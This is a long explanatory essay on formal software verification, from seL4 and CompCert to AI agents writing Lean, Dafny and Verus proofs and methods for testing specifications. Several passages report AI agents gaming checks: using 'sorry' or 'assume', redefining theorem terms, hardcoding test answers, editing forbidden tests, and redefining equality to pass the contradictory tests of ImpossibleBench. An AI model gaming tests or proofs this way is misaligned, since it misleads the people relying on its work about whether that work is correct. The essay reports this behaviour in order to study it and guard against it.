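The consumer doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how. If an attacker changes the code on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the computer rejects the package, or the proof still fits and the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs to sort network traffic. These are hard to trust because they come from ordinary users but run inside the most privileged part of the system.

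The proof guarantees only what the policy requires. A filter can stay within every memory limit and still sort the traffic wrongly, and a policy that required correct sorting would need a longer proof. The consumer also has to trust the checker and the program that computes the formula, but both are much smaller than the producer's tools. This method suits any unreliable producer, including an AI that writes both the code and the proof.

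### The record of hand-made proofs

For a long time people could prove only toy programs correct. Then, in the 2000s, researchers in Australia proved an operating-system kernel correct, and researchers in France did the same for a compiler.

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves out everything that could run elsewhere. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The original proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and leaves out the assembly and the code that starts the machine. The team wrote a specification of what each request to the kernel should do, and proved in Isabelle that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. So as long as the proof's assumptions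 hold, the kernel cannot crash or enter an endless loop. Later proofs showed that the kernel can also stop programs from altering or reading one another's data without permission.

The list function needed one invariant, but seL4 needed more than 150. Many depended on one another, and the invariants took up most of the effort. Fisher and colleagues report two person-years for designing and writing the kernel, eleven for the proof, and nine more for research and tools. They count 480,000 lines of proof and Trustworthy Systems counts 200,000, probably because the counts come from different dates and include different proofs. Ordinary use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the proof against it began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144. Most were slips such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

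CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy, at the French research institute INRIA, wrote it together with a proof in Coq that the translated program behaves like the original. The code and proof total 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why this took so much less work than seL4. The first is that a correct compiler can be defined in one sentence, while a correct kernel has no short definition. The second is that a compiler works in separate stages, so Leroy could prove each stage correct on its own.

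Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) then put CompCert and other C compilers through an unusually severe test. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* describes their tool, Csmith, which generates random C programs. The testers translate each program with several compilers, run the results and compare the outputs. If one compiler's output differs from the others, that compiler is probably wrong. Each program must have only one legitimate meaning, which is hard to ensure because the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

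CompCert also had bugs at first. Six of them produced wrong code, and all six were in the part that reads the programmer's text, which Leroy had not verified. One made the compiled program return 0 for a comparison that should have given 1. Two further bugs came from the mathematical model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. But Yang and colleagues found none in the middle stages, where the other compilers had many of their errors. After Leroy extended the verified part, they spent about six years of processor time testing the new version and found no wrong code. Random testing can't prove that there is none, but they found errors in every unverified compiler they tested the same way.

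Neither seL4 nor CompCert does anything useful by itself. The US defence research agency DARPA set up the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether such components could protect a whole vehicle. DARPA began by giving a team of professional attackers six weeks with the vehicles and all their source code. The attackers connected to a small drone in flight, crashed its operator's computer and flew the drone themselves.

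The researchers then rewrote most of the drone's software, about 80,000 lines in all. They proved that it makes no memory errors, that it ignores any message without valid credentials, and that any valid message that reaches it eventually takes effect, but they did not prove that it flies correctly. The last of the three proved properties is a liveness property, and it covers only messages that reach the drone because an enemy who jams the radio can stop them from arriving. The attackers had another six weeks and did not get in.

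In the next phase the researchers added a computer that ran seL4 with two compartments. One held the verified code, and the other held Linux, an ordinary operating system, with an unverified camera program. The attackers had full administrator rights in the Linux compartment from the start. They could destroy the camera program but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight, even when they attacked while the drone was in the air. Boeing's engineers used a similar arrangement for the software of the Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission from Mesa, Arizona, without the pilot touching the controls.

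These results are impressive, but they are test results, and the account by Fisher and colleagues comes partly from within DARPA. The rules barred physical access and assumed fault-free hardware. However, the attackers knew the full design, which real attackers seldom do. According to DARPA, parts of the US government and of the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the tools. The second phase is the most relevant to AI because it shows that verified code can confine a program that nobody has proved anything about.

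### Why proof remained rare

The figures Fisher and colleagues collected show how much work a proof took before AI could help. The table gives only a combined count where their sources did.

| System | Size in lines | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, microkernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified kernel |
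| CompCert, compiler | 42,000 of code and proof | 3 | its output runs 12% slower than that of GCC at its second optimisation level |
| FSCQ, file system | 24,000 of code and proof | under 5 | 80% of a comparable simple file system |
| certiKOS, hypervisor | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | less than twofold slowdown on most benchmarks |
| RockSalt, browser sandbox | 100 of code, 10,000 of proof | under 2 | faster than Google's own checker |
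| Quark, web browser | 5,500 of code and proof | 0.5 | 24% overhead |

All of these except seL4 and CompCert are research prototypes, and many lack features that users would expect. The loss of speed is mostly modest. Fisher and colleagues attribute it to the extra proof that each optimization requires, which leads researchers to stop optimizing once the program is fast enough.

Labour was the larger problem, and few people could do the work. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal methods experts worldwide at fewer than 5,000. Each later change to a program may also break its proof, which then has to be repaired. When the seL4 team added one feature that affected less than 5 per cent of the code, restoring the proof took about a person-year. A company that competes on release speed has little reason to accept such delays, especially when, as Fisher and colleagues note, the law has not traditionally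 made software makers pay for the damage their bugs cause.

Most companies that wanted some assurance therefore settled for checking weaker properties. Facebook's tool Infer checks each change to the company's mobile apps in under ten minutes, and developers must deal with the errors it reports before they can merge their code. But it checks for only two kinds of error: using a reference that points to nothing, and failing to release resources such as memory.

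Thomas disputes that proof has to be expensive, claiming in his lecture that companies can now produce provably dependable software faster and more cheaply than most produce ordinary buggy software. His main example is Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure room. The US National Security Agency commissioned a new version from the British firm Praxis Critical Systems, whose engineers wrote the specification in mathematical notation and the code in SPARK. An independent team found no defects, and productivity was much higher than on the agency's earlier projects. Thomas is not neutral, because the firm had once been part of his own company. Praxis also proved less than the seL4 team did, because it checked the design against the specification only where the connection was not obvious. Tokeneer is good evidence that precise specifications and automatic checks can save at least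 as much as they cost, but weaker evidence about the cost of a complete proof.

An estimate from within the seL4 team lies between these views. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the personal blog of Gernot Heiser, a leading member of the team, estimates that software built with their method costs much less than traditional high-assurance software, but still two to three times as much as software with little assurance. The kernel's correctness proof had over 20 lines for every line of C, almost all written by hand. The post suggests two ways to close the gap: reducing the lines of proof needed per line of code, and having machines write the proofs.

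## Can AI write programs together with proofs of their correctness?

Language models can now write short programs together with machine-checked proofs of their correctness, though they do less well on whole software projects. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean generating code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code meets it. They contrast this with "vibe coding", in which a model writes a program from a description in everyday language, without a proof.

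### The generate-and-check loop

Take again the function that finds the largest number in a list. A model could produce it in Dafny as follows:

1. The developer supplies the precondition and postcondition and leaves gaps for the code and the proof.
2. The model fills the gaps. Suppose it writes the right loop but gives only 1 ≤ i ≤ n as the invariant.
3. Dafny reports that it cannot prove, at the end of the loop, that no number in the list is greater than *m*.
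4. The model reads this error next to its own attempt and adds the missing half of the invariant, that *m* is the largest of the first *i* numbers. Dafny accepts the program.

For most tasks, Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts. The model could change both the code and the proof between attempts, so it could choose an implementation that was easier to prove correct.

The loop must also guard against cheating, because proof languages have legitimate ways to leave work unfinished. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and in Dafny, "assume" makes the tool accept a statement without proof. A model could also replace the postcondition with "true". Bursuc and colleagues blocked all of these. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a subtler trick. The term "IsGreatest" means that a number belongs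 to a set and that nothing in the set exceeds it. If an agent redefines it to mean only that the number belongs to the set, the theorem looks the same but is much weaker. Lwin's software rejects new definitions that change what the names in a theorem refer to.

Once these loopholes are closed, a sound check remains reliable even if the author isn't, which is also why proof-carrying code can come from a stranger. Kleppmann (2025) points out in the blog post *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates a nonsensical proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. This wastes some computing time. But the checker can't catch a bad specification, because it has nothing to compare it with.

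The loop also suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A proof checker can score any number of attempts without human graders, and it rejects arguments that merely sound convincing. Tests can also score attempts automatically, but a model can learn to pass them without writing a correct program. Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project, reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a C compiler that agents built for the AI company Anthropic contains fixed values put there to satisfy its test suite. This shortcut fails when a proof is required, because the proof must cover every input. But if the model also writes the specification, training can reward it for choosing one that is easy to meet.

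De Moura argues that the content of the feedback matters too. After each step, Lean shows what remains to be proved and which facts are available. An automatic solver may return only pass or fail, which gives a model little to learn from.

### The first large measurement

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, which they took from programming exercises, the documentation of mathematical libraries and earlier verification benchmarks. They used language models to translate many of the specifications from one proof language to another. They report that at least one of nine models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The best single model solved 67.5 per cent in Dafny, 30.9 per cent in Verus and 17.9 per cent in Lean. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and some of the specifications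 are too weak.

Models did best with Dafny, a solver-based tool, and worst with Lean, which seems to contradict de Moura. Dafny did better partly because its solver fills in many proof steps itself. It also uses ordinary mathematical integers, while in Verus the model has to show that every number fits in the space the machine gives it. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models had trained mostly on mathematics. They also note that a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof constantly, while their models received it only five times per task. The experiment therefore withheld most of the feedback that de Moura values.

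Bursuc and colleagues also repeated an older test, in which the code already exists and the model adds only the invariants and other hints that Dafny needs. The best result rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 96 per cent a year or so later. The later figure again combines several models, so the fairer comparison is with the best single model, which scored 89 per cent.

### Why scores range from 5 to 100 per cent

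Published scores on newer benchmarks are hard to reconcile until one looks at what the model receives and how many tries it gets. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected 1,006 problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a Rust program, a Verus specification and a proof. They tested ten models, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best overall. Its success rates on a single attempt were:

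| The model receives | The model writes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| a description in English | code | 97.51% |
| a description in English | a specification | 57.16% |
| the specification and the code | a proof | 13.82% |
| a description in English | all three | 6.76% |

The last figure is low because three things have to go right on the same problem. If they were independent, the end-to-end rate would be the product of the first three rates, 7.7 per cent. On an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5's end-to-end rate was 5.29 per cent.

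The proof rate has changed most since then. When Xie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 repair its proofs for up to ten rounds on a sample of 200 problems, its success rate rose from 14.5 to 48.5 per cent. With ten fresh attempts and no error messages, it reached only 20.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from the feedback rather than the extra attempts.

A few months later the verification company Asymptotic reported solving the entire proof task. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. Agents could submit a proof up to 40 times per theorem, with unlimited use of Lean between submissions, but no theorem needed more than seven.

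The newer model and the extra feedback both seem to have helped. Serbanuta and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Those Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them in training. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before, which makes the main result harder to attribute to memorization. The report describes the company's own product, but anyone who has the files can recheck the Lean proofs.

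However, the agents received the specification and the code, so their 100 per cent should be compared with the 13.82 per cent in the table, not the 6.76 per cent. An end-to-end success also requires a correct specification, which GPT-5.5 wrote in only 57 per cent of cases. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, tried the whole task on the LeetCode problems, using several cooperating agents and the older Claude Opus 4.7. They succeeded on 7.79 per cent of the problems, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.5, though their agents had more chances to repair mistakes.

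Scores show a similar spread on *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 500 proof tasks from 23 real Lean projects. The best model in the original tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved 34.8 per cent when it had to find the relevant definitions in the project, and 41.0 per cent when the researchers picked them out for it. On their easier subset of 100 tasks, in which the model sees every earlier lemma (a proved intermediate result) in the same file, it solved 65. By October 2026 Lwin had reported 100 out of 100 on this subset for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 5. Under stricter rules the score was 89, because some proofs relied on lemmas that the projects had left unproved or had not passed fully through Lean's kernel. Logical Intelligence, a company that builds AI provers, claims 94 for its Aleph Prover but doesn't give details of what the system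 could access. Lwin did not run the full set of 500, so the 100 per cent can't be compared directly with Gemini 3 Pro's 41.0 per cent on that set.

Verina falls between these extremes. It has 189 short Lean tasks, and in the usual test the model receives a specification and writes both code and proof. Bursuc and colleagues found that nine models together solved 25 per cent. *WybeCoder* (2026) raised the score from 15 to 55 per cent on a small budget by using an automatic solver for part of each proof. In *P³* (2026), a plain agent with Opus 4.7 solved 68.8 per cent, and 74.6 per cent when it planned the program and the proof together. Some accepted programs would be useless in practice, for example because their running time grows exponentially, which the specifications allow.

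Whole projects remain harder. *Vero* (2026) gives agents 43 software projects, each with several modules, and requires them to write all the code and all the proofs in Lean. The strongest agent completed 27, and no agent completed any of another 10. The strongest agent satisfied more than 80 per cent of the individual specifications, but it failed on whole projects because it did not find the invariants that several modules share or build up reusable lemmas. Interdependent invariants also took most of the effort in verifying seL4.

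### How agents built lean-zip

Benchmarks measure exercises, so it is worth looking at a piece of software that people use. zlib is a C library that compresses data, and countless programs contain it. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, had AI agents rebuild it in Lean and prove it correct. The result is lean-zip. The agents ran Claude, with no special training for proofs and little human guidance. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, puts their number at ten. De Moura describes the work in four steps:

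1. The AI wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The new version passed the existing zlib test suite.
3. The AI stated the important properties as theorems and proved them.
4. It began a faster version, with a proof that this behaves like the readable one. When de Moura wrote in February 2026, this step was still in progress.

The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns exactly the original.

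The one-gigabyte limit comes from the way the AI ensured that the function ends, not from compression. Lean requires a guarantee that a function always ends, and a common way to provide one is to give the function a supply of "fuel" that drops with every step. The AI chose a supply that it could prove sufficient for data below one gigabyte. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. In a later version of the theorem, shown in slides from June 2026 (developers of Lean, 2026), the caller sets the maximum size.

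The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, or to be in the zlib format. A pair of functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The evidence that lean-zip works with other zlib software comes from the test suite. kirancodes later tested the library with random inputs and found bugs only outside the proved code. De Moura notes that zlib is an easy case, because it does one thing at a time and has a clear written standard, unlike a database or a distributed system.

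### Why software is harder than mathematics

AI provers have advanced faster in mathematics. Lwin's system, running Opus 5, proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university mathematics competition, for an average of $4.72 each. De Moura reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent formalised a much larger proof, that of the Prime Number Theorem, in three weeks and 25,000 lines of Lean.

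Mathematicians who use Lean share one large library, Mathlib, which held more than 270,000 theorems by June 2026. A model can learn its contents in training and use them in almost any proof. Software projects have much less in common. Each defines its own data structures, lemmas and rules for how a program runs, which a model has to learn while working on the proof. Xin and colleagues found that the more of these definitions and lemmas a proof depends on, directly or indirectly, the less likely a model is to find it. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for Lean proofs, solved under 6 per cent of VeriSoftBench. The two largest projects in the benchmark are also far too long for a model to read at once.

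Proof assistants can also be too slow at proving facts about software. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a tiny program that reads a number *b*, sets *a* to *b*, and then repeats the commands for adding *a* to itself and subtracting *b* from *a* many times. It is easy to see that *a* always ends up equal to *b*, but with Lean's standard tools, the proof time grew faster than the length of the program. Lean's developers have since built a new framework, SymM, whose proof time grows in proportion to the length, at least up to 1,000 repetitions. They say that without it, verifying something as large as the messaging software Signal would be too slow.

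Programs also change, so unlike a mathematician who has published a proof, a software team has to repair its proofs after each release.

### Keeping proofs up to date

The work of maintaining proofs used to be one of the strongest arguments against using them. Adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of repairs to its proofs. AI agents are well suited to this work because the old proof shows the general approach and the checker identifies each place where it no longer works.

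The best-documented of the Lean projects concerns Move, a programming language for blockchain contracts. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore wrote a 39,000-line proof that Move's borrow checker, which stops programs from using the same data in conflicting ways, is correct. Sergey supplied the new ideas, while Claude handled the routine cases, reused patterns from earlier cases and repaired proofs after changes. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. The time saved depends on that estimate, since there was no comparison group.

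Microsoft is rewriting its cryptographic library SymCrypt in Rust and verifying it in Lean. Its engineers keep changing the code to suit particular processors, and the proofs must then be updated. Son Ho, who works on the project, claims, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Lean's developers quote this in their slides but give no figures to support it.

Several other efforts from 2026 test how little human work is necessary:

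- Don Syme of GitHub set agents to study three existing codebases, write specifications and prove them. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports more than 1,200 theorems and real bugs in the autopilot of a drone.
- Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes the translation of 1,276 statements from a Rocq textbook into Lean, with proofs that the translations are faithful. Models managed 97 per cent alone. The company estimates that people would have needed almost three years of work for the whole task.
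- Google is building a tool called Anneal, with which developers write Lean specifications in the comments of "unsafe" Rust code, where the compiler's usual protections don't apply. In a demonstration, Google's coding tool Antigravity wrote unsafe Rust and proved it sound.
- Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO have started a joint project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation.

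The first two are the organisations' own accounts, and the last two come from slides by Lean's developers. The translation at Theorem Labs had an advantage most software lacks, because the original text determined what a correct result was and software could generate the specifications automatically.

### Will this become ordinary practice?

Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering by making proofs cheaper. He argues that for most software, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them. The proof of seL4 took about half a person-day per line of code. At that rate, a typical VeriContest program of 33 lines would take one person more than three weeks, whereas Asymptotic's agents cost under two dollars per problem. The comparison favours the agents, because contest problems are self-contained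 while the parts of an operating system depend on each other, but that alone can't explain so large a difference.

Kleppmann adds that AI increases the need for proof, since people can't review all the code that models produce. He would like to stop reading it, much as programmers don't read the machine code from a compiler. De Moura expects proof to speed up development. Makers of aircraft and medical devices spend years on certification, and he thinks verified code could cut this to weeks. He gives no example of a regulator that has accepted this, and as Lean's founder he has an interest in the outcome.

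Reading the specification instead of the program saves reviewers time only if the specification is shorter. In VeriContest the median program has 33 lines and the median specification 26, so a reviewer who reads only the specification saves little. The saving is greater for a compiler, where one sentence can define correctness. Another option, which De Moura suggests, is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. Similarly, a legacy program could serve as the specification for its replacement, but the replacement would then have to reproduce any bugs that nobody had noticed in the original.

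A more basic difficulty with legacy code is that the tools don't yet cover all the features programmers use. Xie and colleagues left out problems that need floating-point numbers (the usual way computers represent decimals) or certain common data structures. Serbanuta and colleagues still had to adapt the code or specifications of 27 problems, for instance by replacing hash maps, a standard way to look up data quickly, with plain lists. They say they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' software, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

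Demand is uncertain too. Kleppmann observes that users, not developers, are usually the ones harmed by bugs, and cheaper proofs do not change that. A company that can already sell software with untested corner cases gains little from verifying them, even at a few dollars a function. The early adopters are companies with more to lose. Amazon has verified Cedar, which decides who may access what in its customers' systems, and Microsoft chose to verify its cryptographic library. In both cases a single fault can expose many users, and engineers can state fairly precisely what the software must do.

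## How can we tell whether a specification says what people meant?

The proof about finding the largest number in a list relied on a postcondition with three clauses. Suppose a model writes only one clause, that the result is at least zero. A program that ignores the list and always returns 0 meets this specification, so Dafny accepts the proof, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. The clause also rules out correct programs. The right answer for the list −4, −9 is −4, which is below zero, so a program that returns it can't be proved to meet the specification.

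A specification can be too weak and accept wrong results, or too strict and reject right ones. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a specification "sound" if it does not reject correct behaviour and "complete" if it rejects incorrect behaviour. A bad precondition can do as much damage as a bad postcondition. If the precondition requires a list to be both empty and non-empty, no list qualifies, so there is no input on which a program could fail, and every program meets the specification.

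### What "verified" meant in two experiments

The program that returns 0 comes from Vempaty and colleagues. When a model writes a program together with a proof, they ask whether the verifier accepted the proof, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification matches what the user asked for. Many evaluations report only whether the verifier accepted the proof.

To see how far the answers can differ, they reproduced another team's method, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of them. Of the accepted programs, only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that referred to a condition or function defined in the specification file. Another 3.4 per cent had a postcondition without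 such a reference, and 94.7 per cent had no postcondition. On two other sets of exercises, 2.7 and 2.3 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition with such a reference.

The likely cause is the worked example in the prompt, which shows a function without a postcondition, followed by a few calls with their expected results. Dafny assumes these results during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. The proofs therefore established that the programs end and contain no illegal operations, but not that their answers are right. Vempaty and colleagues blame the single figure used to summarise the method, not the method itself, which was not designed to prove more.

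They also caution that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. A function that doubles a number might have the postcondition *r* = 2*x* next to its code. This fully specifies the function's result, but their check rejects it because it doesn't refer to anything in the specification file. A named condition defined as "true" would pass. The 1.9 per cent figure therefore measures how programs are organised. The 94.7 per cent figure is stronger evidence of a problem, since a function without a postcondition guarantees nothing about its result.

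Their own system discards any program that lacks the reference. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 per cent) for one set of Rust exercises failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) failed. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could also explain the failures, and the experiment did not separate these causes.

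The other 1,316 LeetCode programs had a proof and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them passed a further set of checks that included their preconditions and postconditions. So a program can be right while its specification is poor. A poor specification does no harm until somebody changes the program. If the change introduces an error that the specification doesn't rule out, the verifier will accept the new version. All these figures come from one model, and other models or prompts might do better.

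### Trying the specification on right and wrong answers

Engineers can test a specification much as they test a program. Post2Exe, a tool by Xie and colleagues, turns a postcondition into a small program that takes an input and a proposed output and accepts or rejects the pair. A good postcondition accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one. The clause "at least zero" fails this test because it accepts the wrong output 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

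The test is more informative when the wrong outputs are plausible, because even a weak specification may reject absurd ones. To produce wrong outputs, Xie and colleagues asked a model for five plausible but flawed versions of each program, used a tool to make small mechanical changes to the code, and altered correct outputs directly. A typical problem had about 270 right outputs and 2,600 wrong ones.

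They then ran Post2Exe on the specifications in their own benchmark and found 60 incomplete postconditions, even though their procedure already included expert review. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification didn't rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8. Post2Exe could convert 85 per cent of the postconditions, and people had to review the rest. Some of those apply to infinitely many values, which no program could check one at a time.

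In another example from Lahiri, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. The correct version requires an element to be in the result if *and only if* it occurs in both lists.

Where a specification can't be run, a model can try to prove that the specification accepts a particular output. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, did this in Rocq for all 164 HumanEval problems. A proof that a specification accepts a wrong output shows that the specification is faulty, but a failure to find a proof is inconclusive. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed on 28 per cent of the problems. Even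 with specifications written by experts, the best model could prove that all the right outputs were acceptable on only 30 per cent of the problems, so the low score reflects the difficulty of the proofs as well as the quality of the specifications.

Testing specifications also matters when someone translates them. To prove all the VeriContest theorems, Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate 1,007 specifications in another form, and a mistake in restating them could have made the theorems easier to prove. They tested the restated versions on the benchmark's correct and incorrect outputs, which validated 658. For most of the others they relied on review by an AI agent, and for 178 of those the agent reviewed only a sample of 40. The review found no wrong or weakened specification.

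### Changing the program to see whether the specification notices

A second method is to add a bug to the program and check it against the same specification. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification may be too weak. Suppose the postcondition for the list function requires only that *m* occurs in the list. An engineer changes "while i < n" to "while i < n − 1", so that the loop skips the last number. The program can still be verified because it still returns a number from the list. This shows that the postcondition is missing the clause requiring *m* to be the largest number.

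But some changes don't affect what a program does. If the engineer replaces a[i] > m with a[i] ≥ m, the function sometimes overwrites a number with an equal one but always returns the same result as before. The verifier rightly accepts this version under any specification that the original meets.

*MutDafny* (2025) measures how common the two cases are. The tool makes small changes to Dafny programs, and the specifications it was tried on caught 82 per cent of the changes on average. The 30,459 changed programs that still passed were too many to inspect, so the researchers examined 284 that had postconditions. In 77 cases the specification was too weak. Another 157, more than half the sample, were false alarms because the change had not affected the program's behaviour. The researchers could not classify the other 50.

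*DafnyCert* (2026) deals with the false alarms by searching for an input on which the changed program and the original give different results. Such an input proves that the specification allows two different behaviours. The paper also examines specifications in which MutDafny's 40 types of change had revealed no gaps, and introduces nine new types of change to expose behaviour that those specifications left open. A person must still decide whether allowing both behaviours is a fault. For example, there may be several shortest routes between two towns, and a specification that asks for any shortest route should accept them all.

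### Asking the user

The methods so far need correct outputs or a program that somebody already trusts. Benchmarks come with both, but a person with a new request usually has neither. Lahiri argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. For example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 can be read in two ways. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives 1, 2, 3, 4. The other drops every number that occurs more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. Analysis cannot show which one the user meant.

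TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and colleagues developed, looks for points where a request could mean different things and asks the user about them. A model writes several candidate programs and some tests, and TiCoder prioritises inputs for which the programs produce different outputs. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats. Answering such questions takes no knowledge of logic, and in a study with 15 professional developers it raised the share of AI-generated code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small, however, and used benchmark problems.

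An answer about one example may leave other inputs unclear. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) therefore uses multiple-choice questions about whole families of inputs. Each question has a precondition φ, which describes the family, and postconditions ψ₁ to ψₖ, which describe the possible behaviours. Every candidate program must fit exactly one option, so each answer rules out the programs that fit the others. For the list function, φ could be "the list is empty", and the options could be to return 0 or to report an error.

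Both systems can ask only about differences among the candidates, so they never ask about a misunderstanding that every candidate shares. Generating enough different candidates also takes a lot of computation for large programs, as Lahiri notes. People have limited patience too, and Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) warn in *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* that requiring too much user involvement can defeat the purpose of automation.

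Writing the specification twice, in different formal languages, can reveal more differences. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compares the versions a model produces this way. One HumanEval problem asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't mention what should happen if the word to be rotated is empty. When the researchers repeatedly asked the model for a specification directly, one reading was far more common, and a vote would have chosen it. But the two formal languages led to different majority readings, which disagreed about the empty word, so the user could be asked to decide how to handle that case.

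In this example the model's answers were highly consistent within each language, so their consistency did not show that the request was clear. The researchers came across this single case while examining their results by hand, and they leave open how often such a disagreement points to real ambiguity. Two versions from the same model can also share a mistake, which comparing them would not reveal.

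### When the tests are the specification

Most software has no formal specification, and developers record what it should do in a test suite. Brun and colleagues count tests as partial specifications. Tests are easy to run, and people often discover misunderstandings while writing them or trying to pass them. But each test specifies the result for only one case. Human programmers handle the untested cases using common sense about what the software is for. An AI agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass may produce code that does anything in those cases.

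In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents pass tests by going against the evident intent of the task. They altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the descriptions, for instance by changing a test's expected answer from 2, which is correct, to 3. The instructions told the agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An honest agent would therefore score zero, so any pass counts as cheating.

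OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects, when the tests contained one wrong expectation, and 54 per cent when the tests contradicted each other. It passed 2.9 per cent of short contest problems with one wrong expectation. Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected value, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

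On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of cases with loose instructions and in 1 per cent with strict ones. Part of this difference may be due to ambiguity, since the loosest instructions were both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. But the rate stayed above 85 per cent with a version that did not include passing the tests.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several safeguards on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but agents solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that recognises them. Letting agents hand faulty tasks to a human reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. All the models date from 2025, so current models may cheat at different rates.

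Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) later found a similar problem with tests that contain no errors. In *SpecBench*, they gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature on its own, but hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query.

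Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the pass rate for Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although task size explains only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorised answers instead of compiling them.

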